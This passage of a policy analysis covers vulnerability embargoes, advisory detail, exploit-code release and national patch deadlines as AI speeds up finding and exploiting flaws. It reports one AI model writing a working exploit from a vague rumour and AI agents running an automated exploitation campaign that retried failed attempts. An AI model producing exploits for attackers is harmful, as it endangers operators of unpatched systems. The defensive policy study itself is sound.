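A high rate of duplicates doesn't mean that anyone with a model can find the flaw. Suppose 20 other groups search Samba's code, and each has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw during the embargo. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

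1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

A third of flaws would then have duplicates, even though each group misses 98% of them. The kernel's rule assumes that duplicates are more common than this. The kernel's maintainers do describe same-day duplicates, which suggests that many kernel bugs are easier to find than the flaws in the example.

How much a shorter embargo helps depends on when others rediscover the flaw. If others rediscovered flaws at a constant rate and had found a third of them by day 90, they would have found only 6% by day 14, so cutting the embargo to two weeks would avoid most of the risk. But the cut would not help when duplicate reports arrive on the same day, as they often do for the kernel. Even in the older data, more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

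### What secrecy still protects

The danger comes from attackers who find the same flaw, not from a second finder who also reports it privately, and duplicate reports don't show how many attackers are searching. Tarreau thinks that when a model finds a bug, somebody else has very likely found it too and may already be using it. Known attacks give this little support so far. CyberScoop reported that by mid-2026 attackers had exploited only about 1% of known AI-found flaws, though attackers ignore most flaws however they learn of them, and some attacks go unnoticed.

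Joshua Peisach objected in the kernel debate that publishing a little-known bug draws a wide audience to it. Tarreau replied that attackers no longer need the hint. PHP2Shell suggests that Peisach has a point, and that a flaw is less dangerous to most users when one attacker knows of it than when all of them do. At least one outsider apparently knew of the flaws four days before disclosure, but Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit them only after they were public.

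Vulnerabilities can also leak because the people keeping them secret are overworked. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, opened the discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* by asking whether embargoes on AI-found flaws still had any point (Stanley, 2026). His projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, and he says the large number of private reports is leading to more accidental leaks. Working in public would let more people help.

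Stanley also worried that developers who use public AI services to write a fix might leak the flaw into the models' training data. Colleagues told him that new data takes about six months to reach a model, which is longer than any of these embargoes, and that some business contracts forbid training on customers' data. Dahlman makes the same point about timing. Leaks through training data therefore seem a minor risk for now, and a weaker reason to shorten embargoes than the fact that several groups are searching the same code.

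Tarreau no longer waits to release a fix. He removes unneeded details from its description, merges it and releases a new version. This works when he can fix the bug himself within days. Coopersmith lists other maintainers who seem to agree that embargoes have lost their purpose, including developers of the servers that translate website names into internet addresses.

### Whether vendors can patch sooner

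Some vendors can patch quickly. When the security company Calif reported a flaw in two popular web servers in spring 2026, nginx released a fix the next day and an Apache developer wrote one the same day, according to Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* (2026).

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a different study from the survey of automated repair with the same short title, examined the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures and found no noticeable change in how long vendors in general took to fix a reported vulnerability. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, so AI may be helping vendors keep up, but the finding doesn't support a rule that assumes patches now arrive in a fraction of the time.

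Much of the work is handling reports. Rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage that Nick Craig-Wood maintains, received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, about three quarters of which contained something worth looking at (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). The maintainers of curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month.

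The blog Open Source Security (2026) estimates, from experience rather than data, that an embargoed report takes ten times as much effort as an ordinary bug. It proposes handling low- and medium-severity flaws as ordinary bugs. If 30 of a month's 40 reports fell into those classes and an ordinary bug took one hour, the work would drop from 400 hours to 130. Critics usually object that attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious one. The blog proposes raising the severity once somebody finds such a combination, but this helps only if a defender finds it first.

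Haste also produces bad patches. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. Those fixes were not all rushed, so the figure is a baseline that doesn't show how much harm short deadlines add. A failed patch is especially harmful after disclosure, because attackers know where to look and users think they are safe.

Suppose vendors would patch 60 of 100 reported flaws within 14 days and 90 within 90 days. Compared with a 90-day deadline, a 14-day deadline that does not make vendors faster exposes 30 more flaws before their patches are ready. If attackers already know about 3 of those 30, users get a warning about those 3, but attackers learn about the other 27. CPANSec's extensions avoid much of this harm but reduce the pressure on slow vendors.

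Murphy and Stone expect AI to expose "trailing-edge organizations", those with outdated software and few security staff, to more attackers. A longer embargo does not in itself help organisations that patch slowly, although they are often cited as another reason for one. If a company takes three months to install a patch, and the patch and the disclosure both come 30 days earlier, the company is exposed for the same three months, only sooner. Earlier disclosure harms the company if it comes before the patch, or if the embargo would have given the company time to prepare.

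Bagnall therefore treats coordinated patching separately from secrecy. He argues that because AI makes it easier to turn one vendor's patch into an exploit, everyone who ships the same code has more reason to release fixes together. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway that goes further, calling for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate nationally and internationally. But every additional participant can leak, and even the much smaller PHP embargo did not hold.

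The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an embargo that failed when outsiders who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours. No Linux distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. The case supports critics of embargoes, who predict that secrecy will fail, but also defenders, who predict that attacks will follow if a flaw is published before a patch is ready.

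### The rumour of August 2026

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported in August 2026 that a rumour of a flaw was now enough for an attacker to exploit it. The flaw he described was in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers, and let outsiders read files they should not see.

About ten minutes after Madhavapeddy posted a proposed fix for public review, his website received requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that automated watchers were reading public code. He also gave his own agents a vague description of the flaw, similar to a rumour. tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as writing that he could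 have been exploiting the flaw "well before the public patch was available".

The requests could be a coincidence, because scanners constantly try common flaws of this kind on every website they can reach. If his site normally gets one such request an hour, the chance of seeing one in any ten minutes is 15%, but if it gets one a day, the chance is under 1%. His logs from the weeks before would show which rate is closer. There is also no evidence that outsiders broke in anywhere. vuln.today's *Cohttp* entry of 29 August lists no public exploit code and no entry in CISA's catalogue.

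The experiment with the agents is firmer evidence, because one success proves that sharing a vague description is not always safe. It cannot show how often a rumour is enough, and this flaw was a simple one. Madhavapeddy also knew which library to examine and could tell when the agent was right.

A comparison with an agent that gets no hint is still missing. If that agent also finds the flaw, the rumour added little and the embargo was protecting very little, which favours publishing sooner. If it fails, the hint mattered, which favours telling fewer people and saying less. Testing an agent with a false rumour would also be useful, since it would show how often agents find something merely because somebody told them to look.

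The case also bears on Project Zero's early notices, which Willis calls "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The notices leave out the type of flaw, information that Madhavapeddy's agents had. But a notice about a library as small as cohttp would narrow the search much more than one that names "macOS Frameworks", which covers an enormous amount of code, so the same policy carries different risks for different products.

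Madhavapeddy's problem was the exposure during the days of public review before his release. Shortening the maximum embargo would not have solved it, because he was planning to release within a week or two, well under the 90 days the OCaml security team usually allows.

### How much detail an advisory should contain

Tarreau trims vulnerability descriptions so that attackers have to do more of the work themselves. GPT-4 did far better in the 2024 experiment when it had the public descriptions, but a detailed description matters less once a patch is public and a newer agent can read it instead.

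The main reply to Tarreau is that withholding details hurts defenders more than attackers. An administrator with 200 updates waiting needs to know which one is urgent, and someone who can't update yet needs another way to block the attack. CPANSec argues that users should get this information whether or not a fix exists.

The two positions are partly compatible, because an advisory can give the affected versions, severity, any known attacks and a workaround without explaining how to trigger the flaw. The workaround is the hardest part to write safely, since advice to switch off a feature reveals which feature is faulty. But omitting it would mainly hurt users who can't patch, and a capable agent could still find the flaw by studying the fix.

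### When to publish exploit code

The kernel's rules are stricter about exploit code than about descriptions of bugs. Even when a bug found by AI counts as public, the reporter should mention that test code exists and send it only if maintainers ask. Tarreau's reason is that unskilled attackers do the most damage and depend on published code, while serious criminals may have had their own exploit for weeks.

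Defenders also use exploit code, to check whether a patch works and whether their monitoring detects an attack. They can also argue that withholding the code is less useful now that AI can write it for anyone. That argument is probably right for simple flaws such as the one in cohttp. For harder flaws, withholding the code still seems to delay attacks, as Trail of Bits' decision to keep its PHP2Shell exploit private suggests.

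A fixed delay is a compromise between these uses. Project Zero waits 30 days after the patch, which helps users who update promptly, but with the 87-day half-life from Moody's data, 79% of systems would still be unpatched by then. Waiting 90 days would lower that to 49% but would leave defenders without a public test for three months. Giving the code privately to security vendors would help many defenders sooner, but it would leave out those who don't buy security products and let more people leak the code.

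### Open-source fixes that attackers can read first

Open-source projects usually review changes in public, so a fix can be visible before anyone can install it. Calif gave this as a reason for publishing full details of a web server flaw it had found. The fixes for nginx and Apache were already public, and Calif's researchers had used them to find the same problem in Envoy, Pingora and Microsoft's IIS. They notified the maintainers of those products and released the details so that users could apply workarounds. Envoy had patches by 3 June, a week after Calif contacted Apache. Critics could object that the write-up also helped attackers who had not noticed the fixes.

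According to tl;dr sec, Madhavapeddy considers three ways to close the gap and sees a drawback in each. One is for developers to prepare the fix in a private copy of the code on GitHub, but they then lose the automated tests that run on the public copy and are more likely to ship a patch that fails.

Projects can also release each fix as soon as it is ready, as Google does with Chrome. But Chrome is one program that updates itself, whereas a library like cohttp is built into many products, and the maker of each product has to release its own update. Finally, the companies that carry traffic for large websites can block an attack before it reaches the server, but small open-source projects have no shared service that does this for all their users.

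Craig-Wood reports that GitHub used to assign a CVE number to an rclone flaw in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. He releases the patch without waiting for the number and writes "CVE-PENDING" in the changelog. Attackers can read the changelog on the day of release, but a company whose scanner searches for CVE numbers may not learn for another month that it needs the update.

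## How fast organisations should be required to patch

If a company's scanner can't flag a flaw in rclone until the flaw gets a CVE number a month after the patch, the company can miss a 14-day patch deadline before it learns that the patch exists. Whether it has broken a rule depends on when the period for patching starts. Under the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, the period starts when the update is released, so the company would be late. For US federal agencies, it starts on the day CISA lists the flaw as exploited or the day they find it on their own systems, so it might not have started yet.

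### Four deadlines and their clocks

CISA's directive of June 2026 binds civilian federal agencies. It exempts national security systems and applies to contractors only through their contracts. Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reproduces the full text, which sorts flaws by whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and whether a successful exploit gives the attacker total control. Depending on these factors, an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to fix a flaw, or can wait for the next major upgrade, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*.

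Cyber Essentials is a basic security certificate for British organisations. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) gives them 14 days to install updates that fix flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more, flaws the vendor calls critical or high risk, and flaws whose severity the vendor doesn't give. It describes any longer period as a serious risk and warns that a shorter one "may not be practical".

Businesses that handle card payments must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). They must install patches for critical flaws within one month of release and can set their own deadlines for the rest, according to the text in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.3.3*. The rule for external scans is stricter. According to TrustedSec's *PCI DSS Vulnerability Management*, a business must address every flaw of severity 4 or higher within the three-month scan period,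 however it rates the risk itself.

Australia's Essential Eight, a set of protective measures that the government recommends to agencies and companies, has the shortest limit of the four, at 48 hours for flaws that vendors call critical (Bushell-Embling, 2023, *ACSC updates the Essential Eight*). An earlier version already allowed two weeks to patch internet-facing services, or 48 hours if an exploit existed, according to iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight*.

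The last column of the table applies each rule to Larkfile, assuming that everyone rates the flaw critical and that CISA's catalogue is the one that listed it on 23 March.

| Rule | Clock starts | Shortest limit | If the organisation misses it | Larkfile deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's directive | Listing, or discovery on the agency's systems | 3 days | It appears in reports to senior officials | 26 March |
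| Cyber Essentials | Patch release | 14 days | It fails the assessment | 24 March |
| Payment card standard | Patch release | One month | It does not meet the standard | 10 April |
| Essential Eight | Patch release | 48 hours | Its maturity rating falls | 12 March |

CISA's three-day limit ends two days after Britain's 14-day limit because it starts 13 days later. Only the Australian deadline falls before 14 March, the day the thief robbed the accounting firm.

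The American deadline runs from discovery or listing, whichever comes first, and the time allowed shrinks when CISA lists the flaw. Under a literal reading, an agency that found Larkfile's flaw on 13 March would already be a week late on the day of the listing. In practice, CISA seems to count from the listing. It listed the PHP flaws on 26 October, and Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reports that agencies had until Thursday 29 October.

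The penalties also differ. CISA's previous directive did not penalise agencies for missing deadlines, as SecurityWeek notes, and the new one names no penalty either. Cyber Essentials is stricter. It assesses whether an organisation installs *all* urgent updates for operating systems, routers and firewalls within 14 days, according to CyberSmart's *Danzell Question Set Guide* (2026), so an organisation can fail the whole assessment by overlooking one router. Under the Essential Eight, an organisation's overall rating is the rating of its weakest measure, according to Motadata's *The Essential Eight*.

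### What changed in 2026 because of AI

Of the four rules, only the American one has had its deadlines shortened with AI as a stated reason. CISA wrote that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The agency was already moving towards shorter deadlines, since runZero counted 31 catalogued flaws with three-day deadlines when it wrote about the directive. Agencies must follow the full timetable from 7 December 2026, and CISA will review it every year to see whether new technology justifies further cuts.

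The directive also led FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory on 7 December 2026 instead of in June 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules after 7 March 2027. A cloud company that breaks them can therefore lose its federal customers, while an agency that breaks the equivalent rules only receives a bad report.

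In April 2026, Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme made late patching an automatic failure but kept the limit at 14 days. IASME, which runs the scheme, presents the change in its *Important Update* as bringing the scheme into line with the NCSC's recommended practice, not as a response to AI. The NCSC responded to AI on 1 May, when it warned of a "patch wave" and republished its guidance on managing vulnerabilities, according to SQ Magazine. The guidance recommends updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems (Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*).

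The card industry has not proposed a shorter limit. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments* invited suggestions for the next version of the standard in June and July, including changes that would support "AI innovation". Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders don't know whether anyone asked for faster patching. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers* (Malone, 2026) lists the council's announcements up to 10 November, and none of them includes a new deadline.

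Australia adopted its 48-hour limit in 2023, before AI agents could exploit real flaws. The government based the limit on how quickly attackers were already moving (ZDNet's *Australia directs businesses to apply critical security patches faster*). In May 2026, it told its agencies that AI had cut attack times from days to hours and that the Essential Eight was still the right answer (iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). A month later, iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reported that the government would retire the framework in that time and that the replacement may include separate guidance on AI agents.

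### The EU's deadlines for makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the makers of software and connected devices, not the organisations that use them. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, when makers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, fix flaws "without delay" and supply security updates for a declared support period.

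The Act doesn't set a number of days for producing a patch or oblige customers to install one. Reports made under the Act could still help where patch deadlines depend on evidence of attack, because authorities may hear of some attacks sooner than they do now.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents have undermined the Act before most of it applies. The European Commission proposed it ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final text never considers AI as a tool for attackers. On this reading, the Act depends on four assumptions:

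1. Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
2. A maker can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale.
3. Exploitation is rare enough to stand out.
4. Makers can fix flaws before attackers use them.

Mayoral-Vilches accepts that the Act can cope with a flood of newly found flaws, because it lets makers prioritise by risk, but claims that the other changes would make it fail. For example, an agent might find a serious flaw in an unchanged product a week after its assessment, and the certificate would then overstate the product's security.

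But researchers were finding flaws in certified products long before AI, which is why the Act requires updates after the sale. Agents change how many flaws are found and how soon. The objection is stronger for products whose support has ended, and for buyers who take the certificate as a promise of lasting security.

Only around 1% of published vulnerabilities have any known exploitation, and the PHP flaws had few confirmed victims despite millions of attempts. The data so far therefore don't support the claim that exploitation has become constant background noise. The Act's trigger is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, and a failed attempt doesn't provide that evidence. Unnoticed attacks are a more serious weakness, because makers can't report them.

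Mayoral-Vilches bases the claim that makers cannot win the race against attackers on the Zero Day Clock's median of 0 days. Even where that figure reflects real attacks, it covers only the first attacker and does not show how many later attacks a patch stops.

Mayoral-Vilches also makes six testable predictions. One is that agents will do materially better on tests with real vulnerabilities, such as CyberGym, before December 2027, which had already happened by June 2026. Others are still open, including the prediction that by the end of 2028 an EU body will propose taking attackers' growing abilities into account.

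The proposed remedy is to replace the one-time assessment with continuous defence by an AI agent, a product that Mayoral-Vilches' employer, Alias Robotics, sells. In the company's tests, its product cut an attacking agent's success from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. The product combines the AI defender with a firewall and other conventional protections, so the tests don't show how much the AI contributed. The tests also used undefended robots as the baseline, whereas robots with their known flaws patched would better test whether the Act's existing duties are enough.

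### When the first attack comes before the patch

A patch deadline can only reduce the number of break-ins that happen after the patch is released. Suppose 1,000 servers have a flaw, and attackers start four days before the release, breaking into 1% of the remaining servers each day. By the time the patch comes out, they have broken into 39 servers. The total rises to 165 if every owner patches 14 days after the release, but only to 68 if every owner patches after 3 days. The shorter deadline prevents 97 of the 126 break-ins that would have followed the release.

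Neither deadline helps if attackers reach every server on the first day, and the PaperCut campaign suggests that AI agents make this more likely. PaperCut released its patches on 28 August, and the agents reached their first victim on 31 August, the day CISA listed the flaws. A deadline three days after the listing would have fallen on 3 September, but the operator tried 517 servers on 1 September. A deadline three days after the patches would have fallen on 31 August, just as the campaign was starting, but many owners still had no patch to install.

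Patching also doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. For the most urgent flaws, CISA's directive therefore requires "forensic triage", a check for signs of a break-in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's recommended timetable. Within two hours of a listing, the agency decides whether it needs the check. Before installing the patch, it saves evidence, including data in memory that would be lost if the machine were switched off. It finishes its report within 72 hours. Saving the evidence delays the patch slightly, but an agency that patches first may never find out about a break-in.

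*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, from the law firm Wiley, calls the three-day deadline "extremely aggressive" and objects that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. The objection is fair with respect to the timetable, which starts only when CISA lists a flaw. However, if there is no patch, the directive allows agencies to take the machine off the internet or retire it.

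### Which flaws should have the short deadline

A short deadline for every serious flaw is easy to understand and audit, but it creates a lot of urgent work for little benefit. In FIRST's October 2023 example, an organisation that rushed to fix every flaw with a severity score of 7 or higher would have fixed about 25 flaws for every one that anybody attacked. Cyber Essentials uses the same severity threshold.

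Deadlines based on EPSS would have required far fewer urgent patches but missed more of the flaws that were attacked. A new flaw's score can also stay low until someone publishes an exploit, and starting the deadline then may be too late. Waiting for evidence of real attacks before setting a deadline avoids nearly all false alarms, but by then somebody has already been attacked.

Internet exposure is known before any attack, so it is a useful basis for early patching deadlines. It is an imperfect guide, because intruders who get in through one machine can go on to attack others that can't be reached from the internet. There is also much still to debate about what counts as "publicly exposed", according to runZero.

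CISA bases its patching deadlines on exposure and evidence of attack, and does not use EPSS. Paubox reports that at one large agency, only 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

Published summaries differ on which flaws belong in the three-day group. According to Tenable, a security company, the three-day limit and a forensic check apply to any catalogued flaw that gives total control. AFCEA reports that, according to a CISA official, three of the four risk factors are enough for the three-day limit. If the official is right, an easily automated flaw that gives total control of an internet-facing server must be fixed within three days even if nobody has attacked it yet. That rule would protect much better against fast attackers than one that applies only after a flaw is catalogued.

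AI agents could make the three-day group much larger, because they can automate steps that used to need a person. FedRAMP already tells cloud companies to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. This caution is sensible, but if almost every flaw counts as automatable, that criterion no longer helps organisations decide which flaws to patch first.

The evidence favours requiring organisations to patch internet-facing machines within a few days of a patch's release if the flaw is easy to exploit and gives an attacker control. For other machines, the deadline should be shortened when there is evidence of attacks. A uniform three-day rule would make less urgent patches compete with urgent ones for staff time, and most organisations already fail to fix all the flaws on their systems that attackers are known to exploit.

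### The cost of faulty updates

Fast patching leaves less time for testing, and a bad update can stop a business as completely as an attack can. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was not a patch for a vulnerability, but it shows what can happen when an untested change reaches every machine at once.

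Testing for a few more days is worthwhile only if the outages it prevents cost more than the break-ins it allows. If *f* is the chance that an update is faulty, *O* the cost of the outage, *q* the extra chance of a break-in during testing and *B* the cost of that break-in, an organisation should patch at once when

*q* × *B* > *f* × *O*.

Suppose one update in a hundred causes a $20,000 outage, and a break-in costs $1 million. Skipping the tests costs $200 on average, so patching at once pays if the delay would raise the chance of a break-in by more than 0.02 percentage points. Delay easily adds that much risk for an internet-facing server with a flaw under attack, but it may not for an internal machine with a flaw nobody has attacked. If an outage would stop a hospital's equipment, the cost could be large enough to justify waiting to patch even a serious flaw.

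The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) advises boards to tolerate more brief outages and bad patches on internet-facing services in return for faster patching. It recommends automatic patching where a bad patch is unlikely or staff can easily undo it. It also recommends using suppliers that deliver security fixes separately from new features. Installing an update on a few machines first limits the damage from a bad patch, and many faults appear within a few hours.

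### Whether deadlines make anyone patch faster

There is little evidence on whether patching deadlines work. In Moody's data, the half-life of flaws in CISA's catalogue (the time taken to fix half of them) was 20 days shorter than that of other flaws. This difference can't be credited to CISA's deadlines, because they don't bind most of the organisations Moody's studied, and catalogued flaws also get more publicity and tend to be more dangerous. In Verizon's data, the share of flaws that were fully fixed fell, but this doesn't prove that deadlines fail, because organisations also had more flaws to fix.

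CISA is well placed to test whether the three-day deadline speeds up patching, because agencies must report their progress on catalogued flaws. It could compare how quickly agencies fix a flaw on internet-facing machines, which have the three-day deadline, and on similar internal machines, which have longer, before and after December 2026. If the gap between the two groups were the same in both periods, the deadline would have made no difference. CISA would also need to count forensic checks and machines taken offline, because otherwise agencies might appear to patch faster when they had only disconnected more servers.

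### Systems that cannot be patched in time

Automatic updates are most useful where a restart is harmless. Cyber Essentials requires them wherever possible, and the NCSC also recommends automatic "hot" patching (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*). If an organisation can't maintain a service quickly itself, the Australian guidance suggests using a cloud provider that patches for its customers. The organisation then depends on how quickly the provider patches.

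When a patch has to wait, a firewall or traffic filter can block requests that look like the exploit. Defiant did this for WordPress sites during the PHP attacks. Blocking gives organisations more time to patch, but an attacker can change the request until it gets through. The PaperCut operator's agents sorted failed attempts by cause and tried again, and that kind of persistence can eventually get an exploit past a filter.

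Taking the machine off the internet is more reliable. US agencies may meet the three-day limit by fixing, disabling or disconnecting a vulnerable system (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*), and disconnecting it gives them more time for the repair. The Larkfile hospital could have disconnected its server on 11 March and reconnected it after the 20 April update, but it would have lost file transfers with outsiders for almost six weeks. Restricting access to a few known partners would have been less disruptive and still kept out most attackers.

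A system that will never get another patch has to be replaced or isolated. Cyber Essentials requires organisations to remove unsupported software or cut it off from all internet traffic. The Australian guidance recommends looking for internet-facing services every day, removing unnecessary ones, and monitoring unsupported ones more closely until they are replaced. The warehouse that runs the old Larkfile version for years would fail the Cyber Essentials assessment, but the scheme assesses only organisations that apply for its certificate.
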